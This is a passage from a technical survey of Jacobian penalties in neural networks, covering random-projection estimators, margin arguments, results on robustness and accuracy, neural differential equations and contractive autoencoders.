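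A small gradient helps only if the loss is also well below ℓ₀ and the first-order error ω(ε) is small. Their penalty reduces the gradient directly and ordinary training reduces the loss, but the exact version of the penalty does not control ω. They give an extreme example from earlier attempts to defend networks, which rescaled the logits so that the softmax outputs were almost exactly 0 or 1. This makes the gradients tiny at most images, but the Lipschitz constant goes to infinity.

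It is less clear how much the penalty weakens in real training as the network fits more examples. Early on, when the network fits few examples well, the penalty acts on nearly all of them and shapes the weights from which later training starts. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, the penalty raised the test error from 4.36% to 20.31%, which it could not have done if it had become inactive. They also attacked their networks with methods that do not rely on the local gradient, so small gradients at the test images do not alone explain the robustness they measured.

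However, the penalty is very uneven across images. In the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier of Finlay and colleagues, the steepest test image had a gradient about 45 times as long as the average. Such an image in a training set would add as much to the squared penalty as about 2,000 images with gradients of average length. Images that the network already classifies with confidence would add almost nothing, even where its logits change abruptly nearby. A larger λ cannot correct this imbalance, because it multiplies every image's penalty by the same amount. Penalising the derivatives of the logits removes the factor p − y, but each image then has one gradient per class to control instead of a single gradient.

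## Penalising the Jacobian of the outputs

A Jacobian penalty limits how fast a network's outputs can change, whatever the correct answer is. For an input x, training minimises

ℓ(x) + λ‖J(x)‖²_F,

averaged over the training set. Here J is the Jacobian of the outputs and ‖J‖_F is its Frobenius norm, so the second term is the Dirichlet energy of the outputs, estimated at the training points. The label enters only through ℓ, so the penalty can be computed on unlabelled images too. For a single linear layer, the penalty is exactly weight decay.

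### Logits or probabilities

The outputs can be either the logits or the softmax probabilities. If J is the Jacobian of the logits, the Jacobian of the probabilities is FJ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher matrix. When the softmax puts nearly all the probability on one class, every entry of F is close to zero. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) point out in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models* that the penalty on FJ then becomes small, even if the logits change steeply with the input.

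With two classes, the slope of each probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the gap between the logits. If the gap has slope 20, the slope of the probability is 5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.02 at p = 0.999. The squared Frobenius norm of FJ, the Jacobian of the probabilities, falls from 50 to 0.0008, while a penalty on the Jacobian of the logits stays the same. The double backpropagation penalty shrinks similarly on examples the network gets right. But when the network is confidently wrong, the loss gradient is large while FJ is still close to zero, so a penalty on the probabilities has almost no effect on the network's worst mistakes.

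Varga and colleagues found penalties on the logits easier to tune than penalties on the probabilities, but the gain in accuracy was small. On MNIST with 200 training images per class, accuracy was 97.76% with the logit penalty and 97.63% with the probability penalty.

Halving every logit cuts a penalty on the squared norm of the logits' Jacobian to a quarter without changing any decision. Cross-entropy counteracts this, because smaller logits mean less confidence in the correct class, but some of the fall in the Jacobian's norm may still come from lower confidence rather than from a better decision boundary.

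### The margin argument

Jure Sokolić and colleagues used a Jacobian penalty in *Robust large margin deep neural networks* (2017). Etmann says the penalty was meant to enlarge the classifier's margin, the distance from a training point to the nearest decision boundary, so that the classifier does better on new data.

The link between the Jacobian and the margin takes only a few steps. Suppose the logit of class a exceeds that of class b by g at the point x. The gradient of this gap is row a of J minus row b, and its length is at most √2 times the spectral norm of J, which is itself at most ‖J‖_F. To reach the boundary between a and b, a perturbation has to bring the gap down to zero. If ‖J‖_F is at most K all the way there, the distance is at least

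g / (√2 K).

With g = 6, the boundary is at least 2.12 away when K = 2 and at least 4.24 away when K = 1.

This argument works only if the gap g stays large while K falls. If all the logits shrink by half, g and K both halve and the boundary does not move. J must also stay small along the whole path to the boundary, but the penalty acts only at the training points. Varga and colleagues report that, in all their experiments, gradient descent had difficulty finding functions that are flat at those points but jump in between, and instead made the function smoother over its whole domain. This evidence is empirical, so it does not guarantee that J stays small between training points.

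Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, plotted the decision regions of a small digit classifier on random planes through test images. Without regularisation the regions were ragged. Weight decay gave them smoother edges but did not reliably make them larger, while the Jacobian penalty moved the edges away from the test image.

### The cost of the exact penalty

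Backpropagation computes the gradient of one number at a time. The Jacobian of C outputs has C rows, so the exact penalty needs about C double backward passes per training step. Etmann counts L + C(3L − 1) applications of a layer's linear map for the penalty alone in a network of L layers. With 50 layers and 10 outputs, that is 1,540, compared with 99 for an ordinary training step.

For ReLU networks, Etmann reduces the count to 2L − 1 + 2CL, or 1,099 in this example. The saving comes from the forward-backward pass, the last of the four in double backpropagation. Without the σ″ term, this pass is linear in its starting vector, so the program can add up the C starting vectors and run the pass once instead of C times. This saves close to a third of the work when there are many classes. It does not help much with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, though, since the count for 50 layers is still about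 100,000.

### Estimating the norm from a random projection

A random projection removes the dependence on C. Let v be a random vector with C entries whose covariance is the identity, meaning that the average of vvᵀ is I. Then

E‖Jᵀv‖² = E[vᵀJJᵀv] = E[tr(JJᵀvvᵀ)] = tr(JJᵀ) = ‖J‖²_F.

The second step holds because a number is its own trace and the factors inside a trace can be cycled. The third step moves the average inside the trace and replaces the average of vvᵀ with I. This is Hutchinson's trace estimator, which M. F. Hutchinson published in 1989 for work on smoothing splines.

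The vector Jᵀv is the input gradient of the scalar v·z, where z is the vector of outputs. One backward pass computes it, and backpropagating through that pass gives the gradient of its squared length with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation always projects the logit Jacobian onto the direction p − y, while the random version uses a new direction at each step and so covers all directions over time.

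Several distributions for v have the required covariance. The entries can be independent normal variables, or independent values of +1 and −1 with equal probability (a Rademacher vector). One can also draw v uniformly from the sphere of radius √C. Hoffman and colleagues draw a unit vector and multiply the result by C, which amounts to the same thing. (One of their displayed formulas omits this factor, although their algorithm includes it. With ten classes, following the formula would make the penalty ten times too weak.)

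For example, the matrix J with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a squared Frobenius norm of 10. If v = (1, 1), then Jᵀv = (3, 3) and the estimate ‖Jᵀv‖² is 18. If v = (1, −1), then Jᵀv = (1, −1) and the estimate is 2. The other two sign vectors give the same values, so the estimates average to the correct value of 10, but each one is off by 8. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, every sign vector gives the exact squared norm, 9 + 16 = 25.

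| Distribution of v | Standard deviation, rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Standard deviation, diagonal 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.8 | 26.0 |
| Sphere | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Signs ±1 | 8.0 | 0 |

Sign vectors have no error when the rows of J are orthogonal, and normal vectors are the noisiest in both cases because their length varies. Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, state that sign vectors have the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators of this kind. This is true among vectors with independent entries but not in general, since vectors drawn from the sphere have lower variance for the first matrix.

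For the sphere, Hoffman and colleagues prove that the estimate's variance divided by its squared mean is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) for any network. With ten classes this is 1.5, so the standard deviation of one estimate can be 1.22 times the quantity it estimates. Errors for different images are nearly independent, so averaging over a batch of 100 reduces this ratio to about 12%. The estimate is also unbiased, so the errors tend to cancel over many training steps. In their MNIST experiments, one projection per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without a penalty for a small network on MNIST, and about twice as long for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

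### Accuracy with few training examples

Varga and colleagues tested the random-projection penalty on small training sets without the usual data augmentation (adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images). They repeated each experiment ten times with different training images. The table gives mean test accuracies in per cent. The networks in its first three rows also used weight decay. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

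| Training set | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 images per class | 97.40 | 97.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 per class | 55.63 | 59.24 |
| CIFAR-100, 200 per class | 49.56 | 52.49 |
| TinyImageNet, 500 per class | 44.62 | 50.76 |

The Jacobian penalty improved accuracy on photographs substantially, but weight decay improved it more. On the small CIFAR-10 set, weight decay alone raised accuracy from 48.27% to 55.63%, while the Jacobian penalty alone raised it to 50.41%. Combined with weight decay, the Jacobian penalty reached 59.24%, and a much simpler regulariser that discourages overconfident predictions reached 58.30%. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than a point.

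Double backpropagation did better than the random projection on MNIST but worse on photographs. On the small CIFAR-100 set, its accuracy was 48.72%, slightly below that of the network with no gradient penalty.

Hoffman and colleagues used full training sets as well as small ones. Their table of test accuracies and Jacobian norms for the full sets includes results for dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

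| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ‖J‖_F | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ‖J‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

On MNIST, the penalty made the logits about 30 times less sensitive to the input without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, though Hoffman and colleagues had reused λ = 0.01 from MNIST without tuning it. The CIFAR-10 network with dropout alone was the most accurate and also had the most sensitive logits, so a small Jacobian norm is not necessary for good accuracy. With only 30 training images per class, however, the penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 26.6% to 30.0%. This fits the results of Varga and colleagues, since a preference for smooth functions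 should matter most when the training data only weakly constrain the function.

### Noise, attacks and a change of dataset

Hoffman and colleagues also tested the penalty on images that differ from the training images, by training on MNIST and testing on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. They enlarged the 2,007 USPS test images from 16 × 16 to 28 × 28 pixels. Accuracy was 80.4% without regularisation and 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Weight decay did better, with 83.3%, and combining weight decay, dropout and the Jacobian penalty gave 85.7%.

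The results for noise were stronger. When they added random noise to MNIST test images, the network with the Jacobian penalty kept its accuracy better than networks with weight decay or dropout. It also held up better against two iterative attacks. Projected gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss, while limiting the total change to any pixel. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest Euclidean change that alters the prediction. They reported that a suitable λ could typically double the distance to a misclassified image without much loss of accuracy on clean images.

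The Jacobian penalty also did better than adversarial training on MNIST, but the adversarial training was a weak baseline. It used a single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, while the projected gradient descent attack could change a pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

On ImageNet, preliminary results from single runs showed more robustness to attacks but no visible gain against random noise. This is surprising for a penalty that measures sensitivity over all directions together. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network was already robust to this kind of noise. The structure of the norm may also help explain the result. The squared Frobenius norm sums the squared stretches along at most C perpendicular input directions, and its gradient is largest for the directions with the greatest stretch, which are the ones attacks use.

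### Models that predict one step at a time

By 2026, researchers were applying Jacobian penalties to networks that simulate physical systems, such as fluid flows. Such a network predicts the system's next state from its current one, then takes that prediction as its next input. Nie and Suzuki note that, to first order, a small error e in the state becomes Je after one step, where J is the Jacobian of the network's output state with respect to its input state. An error multiplied by 1.05 at each step is 131 times as large after 100 steps, while one multiplied by 0.95 shrinks to 0.6% of its original size. Errors do not compound this way in a classifier, which processes each image only once. In a simulator they do, and the penalty acts directly on the cause.

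A neural differential equation has the same problem in continuous time. The network F_θ(x) gives the rate at which the state x changes, and a numerical solver adds up the changes. Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, bound the distance between the true and predicted states at time t by

(ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1),

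where ε is the network's largest error in the rate of change and L is its Lipschitz constant. With ε = 0.01 and t = 10, the bound is 220 for L = 1 and 2.9 for L = 0.5. It is only an upper limit, but it shows how a network with tiny errors at each moment can still end up far from the truth.

The standard remedy is to train the network on long simulated trajectories, which expose it to its own accumulated errors. This requires backpropagating through every solver step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. A Jacobian penalty with a random projection requires far fewer computational resources. The projection is essential here because the output is a whole physical state, which may have thousands of components.

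#### Matching the true Jacobian

Shrinking the Jacobian has a drawback in this setting, because many real systems amplify small differences. Suppose the true law is dx/dt = x and the model is dx/dt = wx. If training minimises (w − 1)² + 0.1w², the best w is 0.909. Starting from x = 1, the true state at t = 5 is 148, but the model predicts 94. With a penalty of 0.1(w − 1)² instead, which compares the model's Jacobian with the true one, the best w is 1 for any penalty strength.

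Janvier and colleagues penalise the difference between the network's Jacobian and that of the real system. If this difference is at most η everywhere in spectral norm, the network's Lipschitz constant is within η of the true one, so the network is neither much too sensitive nor much too smooth. When the equations are known, automatic differentiation can compute the true derivatives in random directions. When they are unknown, the change in the system's velocity between consecutive observations gives the derivative in the direction of motion. A single path does not give the derivatives in other directions, and noise in the data becomes a problem when the time step is very short.

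Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, explain why shrinking misses part of the error. Let F be the true rate of change, J_F its Jacobian, J_θ the network's Jacobian, and e = F − F_θ the network's error in the rate. If the true and simulated states start at the same point, then after two steps of length Δt with the simplest solver (Euler's method) they differ by approximately

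2Δt e + Δt² [(J_F − J_θ)F + J_θ e].

A penalty on the size of J_θ reduces only the last term. The term (J_F − J_θ)F is small only if the network's Jacobian agrees with the true Jacobian in the direction the system moves. If J_F is not small, making J_θ small can increase this term. The whole bracket equals J_F F − J_θ F_θ, the difference between the true acceleration and the model's. Janvier and Meunier also use this difference as a penalty.

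They trained networks on short stretches of a trajectory and tested them on trajectories five to eight times as long. The two systems were a rotating rigid body and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. On the rigid body, shrinking the Jacobian performed worst of the methods they compared, while matching the acceleration performed best and even beat a network trained on longer stretches. On the chaotic equation, shrinking stabilised the simulation, but a version of Jacobian matching that needed only observed trajectories had the lowest error. These are small benchmark problems, and the poor result of shrinking on the rigid body may be partly due to tuning, because they chose λ on short trajectories, where later divergence is hard to foresee.

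Nie and Suzuki keep the shrinking penalty but let its strength vary over space. A uniform penalty blurs shocks, the places where pressure or velocity changes almost abruptly, much as too much viscosity would. Their method, JAWS, has a small additional network that outputs a tolerance s for each location, and the penalty there is

½e^(−s)‖J‖²_F + ½s.

For a given J, the best choice is e^s = ‖J‖²_F, which turns the expression into ½ plus the logarithm of ‖J‖_F. The derivative of the logarithm is 1/‖J‖_F, so the pressure is weakest where the Jacobian is largest, the opposite of a squared penalty. Nie and Suzuki tested JAWS on a one-dimensional equation with shocks and on two-dimensional flow past a cylinder. They report that training with JAWS over windows of 5 steps could match the long-term accuracy of ordinary training over 10 steps.

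### Jacobian alignment in classifiers

A classifier's Jacobian can contain parts that contribute nothing to the prediction. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) consider networks that are linear in a region around each training point, as ReLU networks are, so that f(x) = Jx + b there. Suppose x = (1, 0) and one row of J is (2, 3). The 3 has no effect on the output because it multiplies zero. Replacing it with 0 leaves the output at x unchanged and reduces the row's squared length from 13 to 4. Ordinary training does not directly remove the 3, because the loss at x does not depend on it, but a Jacobian penalty does.

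If nothing useless remains in J, every row is a multiple of the training point x. Walker and colleagues call such a classifier normal-aligned. They prove that, among classifiers for which ‖J‖²_F + ‖b‖² stays within a fixed limit at each training point, the one with the lowest loss is normal-aligned. The proof assumes that the data are "sparse", meaning that suitable aligned classifiers exist and can change the loss on one example without affecting the others.

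Alignment also gives the largest margin for a linear piece of this kind. Let d be the difference between the rows of J for the correct class and a rival, and β the difference between their offsets in b. The distance from x to the boundary between the two classes is (d·x + β)/‖d‖. If β/‖d‖ is bounded above, this distance is greatest when d points in the direction of x. Without that bound, one could make J zero and rely on b alone, which would put the boundary of the linear piece infinitely far away. But a network whose Jacobian is zero everywhere is constant on each of its linear regions, and Walker and colleagues found that forcing Jacobians to zero severely damages performance.

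Their training method, GrokAlign, penalises the norm of the Jacobian to encourage alignment. They tested it on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only after much more training. The table gives the number of passes through the training data before the network reached good test accuracy, averaged over ten random starts.

| Task | Ordinary training | GrokAlign |
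|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 97 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 |
| Modular addition | 265 | 166 |

Two other methods for speeding up grokking were much less consistent. However, these figures are measured in passes through the data rather than time, and each pass takes longer with a Jacobian penalty. If the slowdown is similar to the 1.3 to 2 times that Hoffman and colleagues measured, the gains on XOR and modular addition could largely disappear, while those on parity and MNIST would remain large.

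It is less clear how much alignment matters for ordinary image classifiers. Walker and colleagues found that networks trained on a subset of MNIST became less aligned as data augmentation increased. When the training set contains many similar images, the outputs at neighbouring points constrain the Jacobian in more directions than x alone. Components that seem useless for one image may be needed to classify another.

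## Contractive autoencoders, the penalty on a learned code

A Jacobian penalty can also regularise a network trained without labels, such as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. The encoder f turns the input x into a list of numbers h = f(x), called the code, and the decoder g turns the code into a reconstruction r(x) = g(f(x)). Training lowers the reconstruction error, for example ‖x − r(x)‖². Around 2010, researchers often trained autoencoders on unlabelled images and then used the encoder's weights to initialise a classifier.

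If the code is shorter than the input, the autoencoder has to compress the input. With linear units, it then finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. But the codes used for classifiers were often longer than the input, and an autoencoder with a longer code can reach zero error by copying the input without extracting anything useful.

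Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, prevent this by minimising

L(x, r(x)) + λ‖J_f(x)‖²_F,

summed over the training set. L is the reconstruction error and J_f is the Jacobian of the code with respect to the input, so the second term is the Dirichlet energy of the code, estimated at the training points. The name "contractive" refers to its effect, since an encoder with a small Jacobian maps nearby inputs to codes that are closer together than the inputs were.

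### The penalty for a sigmoid layer

Their encoder is a single layer, h = s(Wx + b), where s is the sigmoid function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), applied to each entry. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), so the derivative of hidden unit i with respect to input j is hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)Wᵢⱼ. Squaring these derivatives and adding them up gives

‖J_f(x)‖²_F = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

Each hidden unit adds its squared slope times the squared length of its weight vector to the penalty. For example, a unit with two inputs and weights 3 and 4 has a squared length of 25. If the unit's output is 0.5, its slope is 0.25 and it adds 0.0625 × 25 = 1.56. At an output of 0.9 it adds 0.20, and at 0.99 it adds only 0.002.

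Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the weights or by pushing units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The derivative of a unit's contribution to the penalty with respect to its bias is 2(h(1 − h))²(1 − 2h) times the squared length of its weight vector, which is −0.32 for this unit at h = 0.9. Because this derivative is negative, gradient descent on the penalty raises the bias and moves the output closer to 1.

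The formula contains only the weights and the outputs of the hidden units, which the forward pass has already computed. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore differentiate it without having to differentiate through a backward pass, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error. The formula applies only to encoders with one layer. The Jacobian of a deeper encoder is a product of matrices, for which the penalty does not reduce to such a simple sum. Early work mostly built deep encoders by training one contractive layer on top of another.

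Other activation functions change only the slope. *Contractive De-noising Auto-encoder* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives the slope for tanh as 1 − h². For a linear encoder the slope is 1, so the penalty is again just weight decay.

### Contraction against reconstruction

On its own, the penalty would make the code constant. The reconstruction error prevents this, but only in some directions. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, a technical report on the same method, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) consider data that lie near a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) in the space of all images. Shifting or rotating an object moves its image along the surface, and most other pixel changes move it off. The decoder can tell neighbouring training images apart only if their codes differ, so the code has to respond to movement along the surface. Nothing in the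 training set requires the code to respond to movement off the surface, so the reconstruction error does not oppose the penalty in those directions.

A linear example shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose the data have mean zero, with variance 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, and the autoencoder has one hidden unit for each axis. A unit with weight w produces the code wx, and a decoder with the same weight reconstructs w²x. If v is the variance along the axis, the objective is

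(1 − w²)²v + λw².

The best w² is 1 − λ/(2v), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, w² is 0.95 on the first axis and 0 on the second, so the code retains the first direction almost intact and drops the second, even though the penalty is equally strong in both.

A linear encoder has the same Jacobian at every input, so it can only fit a flat surface. With sigmoid units, the Jacobian depends on the input x, so the directions to which the code stays sensitive despite the penalty can differ from one image to the next.

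### Evidence from trained encoders

To see which input directions still affect the code, Rifai and colleagues computed the singular values of J_f, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. On CIFAR-bw, a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10, the contractive autoencoder had the fewest large singular values and the steepest decline, as one would expect if the code responds to only a few directions around each image. Denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy, came second. Plain and weight-decayed autoencoders showed no such pattern.

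They also used each encoder, with 1,000 hidden units, to initialise a classifier, which they then trained further with labels. The table gives the test error in per cent, the average norm of J_f before the labelled training as a multiple of the contractive autoencoder's, and the share of saturated units (output below 0.05 or above 0.95).

| Autoencoder | MNIST error | Norm | Saturated | CIFAR-bw error | Norm | Saturated |
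|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14 | 1 | 86% | 47.86 | 1 | 86% |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18 | 1.2 | 18% | 54.81 | 2.1 | 20% |
| Denoising, pixels set to zero | 1.57 | 10.8 | 68% | 49.03 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Weight decay | 1.68 | 6.8 | 13% | 55.03 | 14.5 | 23% |
| None | 1.78 | 24.0 | 50% | 55.47 | 18.7 | 23% |

The contractive autoencoder had the lowest error on both datasets, though on MNIST it beat Gaussian denoising by only four images out of 10,000. Rifai and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian norm correlates strongly with the final error. There is a correlation, but it is loose. On MNIST, weight decay gave a smaller norm but a higher error than denoising with deleted pixels. On CIFAR-bw, the two denoising autoencoders had almost the same norm, but their errors differed by nearly six points. Saturation matches the errors on CIFAR-bw better than the norm does, but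 it doesn't match them on MNIST, where Gaussian denoising had a low error with few saturated units.

Stacking a second contractive layer on the first lowered the error on all seven harder tasks tested, which included rotated digits and digits on cluttered backgrounds. Two contractive layers had a lower error than three denoising layers on four of the seven, though on one of those four the gap was well within the confidence intervals. For digits on a background of random noise, three layers of restricted Boltzmann machines, an older probabilistic model, had a much lower error than two contractive layers (6.73% compared with 10.90%).

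### The scaling loophole

In the linear example, the encoder and decoder had the same weight. Suppose instead that they have separate weights, w and u. Any pair with uw = 1 reconstructs the data perfectly, and the penalty is λw². With w = 0.01 and u = 100, the penalty is a ten-thousandth of its value at w = u = 1, and it approaches zero as w shrinks. Shrinking w only rescales the code, which still preserves both axes equally well. A sigmoid layer allows the same rescaling, because the sigmoid is nearly linear where its output is close to 0.5.

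Rifai and colleagues tie the weights, using the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix as the decoder's. This prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the encoder's weights and enlarging the decoder's to compensate, because shrinking one matrix shrinks the other and the reconstruction suffers. Alain and Bengio (2012) say in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* that the success of the contractive objective depends strongly on this constraint.

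Tied weights do not prevent the opposite way of lowering the penalty, which is to increase the weights. If a unit's switching point is at distance 1 from a training example, the unit adds 0.039 to the penalty with weight 1 and 0.0000002 with weight 10. The larger weight makes the unit's output flatter at the example but makes it change more abruptly between examples. Since 86% of units in the trained encoders were saturated, training may well have lowered the penalty this way to some extent.

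Measuring contraction at larger distances partly tests whether the encoder does more than rescale its input. Rifai and colleagues picked random points at distance r from an image and divided the distance between the two codes by r. Rescaling alone would give the same ratio at every r. For the contractive autoencoder, the ratio rose with r until r was about the largest distance between two training examples, then fell. The contraction is therefore local and not just rescaling, but the ratio would also rise if hidden units were flat at the data and steep in between. Rifai and colleagues want some of this steepness, since distinct images need distinct codes, but the curve doesn't show whether the steep parts are in sensible places.

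### Penalising the whole reconstruction map

Another way to close the scaling loophole is to penalise the Jacobian of r(x) = g(f(x)), because any factor that the encoder loses and the decoder gains cancels in r. A denoising autoencoder does this implicitly. Suppose its noise ε is Gaussian with variance σ² in every component. To first order, r(x + ε) is r(x) + J_r ε, so the average squared error is

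E‖r(x + ε) − x‖² ≈ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²_F.

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. There is also a term with the second derivatives of r, but it contains the factor r(x) − x, which becomes small as the reconstruction improves. (Noise has a similar effect on other losses, which the next section derives.)

In their technical report, Rifai and colleagues argue for penalising the code anyway, because a classifier keeps only the encoder and gains nothing from a flat decoder. Since J_r is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's, training might also reduce J_r by flattening the decoder, which makes reconstruction harder. Chen and colleagues combined the penalty on the code with corrupted inputs. On 9,000 MNIST test images, this raised accuracy from 93.11% to 93.31% with a 100-unit code and from 93.31% to 93.77% with a 50-unit one. These gains are slight, given a sampling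 error of about 0.26 points at this test size.

#### Reconstruction and the density of the data

Alain and Bengio worked out what the best reconstruction map is when nothing limits the network's capacity and the data are unlimited. If p is the density of the data, then for small σ

r(x) ≈ x + σ²∇log p(x),

whether the training uses Gaussian noise or the explicit penalty on J_r. The arrow from an input to its reconstruction points towards more probable inputs, and dividing it by σ² gives an estimate of ∇log p, which statisticians call the score.

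For one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean zero and variance v, the best map is exactly r(x) = xv/(v + σ²). With v = 1 and σ² = 0.1, it maps x = 2 to 1.818, which gives an estimated score of −1.82, while the true score is −2. With σ² = 0.01, the estimate is −1.98. The error arises because the estimate is the score of the noisy data. Pascal Vincent showed this in 2011 for denoising autoencoders of a particular form. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rely on the same relation.

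The result also makes the argument about directions precise. The Jacobian of r is approximately I + σ² times the matrix of second derivatives of log p. The map therefore scales small displacements by about 1 along the data surface, where log p hardly curves, and by a smaller factor across it, where log p falls steeply. In the Gaussian example with σ² = 0.1, the factor is 0.91 for v = 1 and 0.09 for v = 0.01.

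Some researchers had treated reconstruction error as a measure of how improbable an input is. Alain and Bengio showed that it measures the length of the score, the gradient of the log density, so it is also small where the density has a minimum. When they trained denoising autoencoders on points along a spiral, the arrows from inputs to their reconstructions vanished both on the spiral and halfway between its arms. They got better results with untied weights, as one might expect, since a penalty on the whole map can't be evaded by scaling down the encoder and scaling up the decoder.

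Their spiral plots are illustrations, since they show the two most visually appealing outcomes of several training runs. The theorem needs a small noise level σ, but in practice an autoencoder trained with a very small σ is never trained on inputs away from the data, so its arrows there can point in any direction.

#### Applying the map repeatedly

If each application of the map moves an input towards more probable ones, repeated application should bring it to a peak of the density. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) study this repetition for codes, repeatedly decoding a code and encoding the result. If the combined map shortens the distance between any two codes by at least a fixed factor, every starting code converges to the same fixed point. If it contracts only locally, there can be many fixed points, or attractors, each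 of which attracts the codes in the region around it.

They argue that most autoencoders are locally contractive without any explicit penalty, because the usual initialisation, weight decay, short codes and data augmentation all encourage contraction. In an autoencoder trained on MNIST, they found a single attractor at the start of training and increasingly many as it continued. They also computed 4,096 attractors of the autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, starting from random noise. Combinations of these attractors reproduced test images from six datasets better than combinations of random codes did. The attractors therefore hold information about images, although they were computed without using any.

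Too much contraction seems to make an autoencoder memorise. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. Those with codes of at most 16 numbers had attractors that closely resembled individual training images, and they reconstructed new images worse. The researchers attribute this to strong regularisation of the Jacobian. However, a short code limits how many directions the map can respond to but not how strongly it responds, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of contraction from that of low capacity.

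### Using the directions that survive

The penalty on J_f controls the code's slope only at the training points. *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder* also penalises the code's second derivatives (its Hessian) to keep the code flat further away from each example. Computing all the second derivatives would take a lot of computation, but random sampling can estimate their size. For small random noise ε, the difference between the Jacobians at x + ε and x is roughly the Hessian applied to ε, so the average squared norm of this difference is proportional to the sum of the squared second derivatives.

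The surviving directions are useful for classification too. In 1992, Simard and colleagues introduced tangent propagation, which penalises changes in a classifier's output along chosen input directions. If u is the change in an image when it shifts slightly to the right, and J is the Jacobian of the classifier's output, the penalty is ‖Ju‖². It acts only along u and leaves the perpendicular directions free. For an output with gradient (2, 1) and u = (1, 0), the penalty is 4, whatever the gradient's second entry. The drawback is that someone has to know in advance which transformations preserve the class.

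Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011), in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, get the directions from an autoencoder instead. At each training image, they find the input directions that the encoder's Jacobian stretches most, which are the ones the autoencoder preserves, and train the classifier to be insensitive to them. This makes sense if each class has its own surface, with a region of low density between them, because moving along a surface then never changes the class. If two classes share a surface, as sloppily written 4s and 9s might, the penalty would blur the boundary between them. Rifai and colleagues reported record accuracy for the time.

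A second contractive layer has to reconstruct the first layer's code, so it must stay sensitive to whatever that code preserves and does not learn this insensitivity by itself. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Bengio and colleagues, 2012) therefore adds a term that penalises changes in the second code when the first code moves by JJᵀε, where J is the first encoder's Jacobian and ε is random noise. Multiplying by JJᵀ scales the noise by the squared singular values of J. If these singular values are 2 and 0.1, the movement is 400 times as large in the first direction as in the second. The term thus acts mostly along the data surface and needs no singular value decomposition for each image.

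### Layer-wise penalties in classifiers

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied the contractive penalty to ordinary classifiers. They had first trained autoencoders as a filter to turn adversarial MNIST images back into the originals. The filter removed most of the errors, but an attacker who knew about it could treat the filter and classifier as one network and fool that. For a convolutional network, the average perturbation needed fell from 0.095 for the classifier alone to 0.038 for the combined network. They concluded that the classifier itself had to be trained to be smooth.

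Gu and Rigazio's deep contractive network would ideally penalise the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its input. They considered this too computationally demanding, so they instead summed a penalty over the layers, each term measuring the size of the Jacobian of one layer's output with respect to that layer's input. Each term has the same simple form as the contractive autoencoder's penalty. If the layers' Jacobians are all small, the Jacobian of the whole network is also small.

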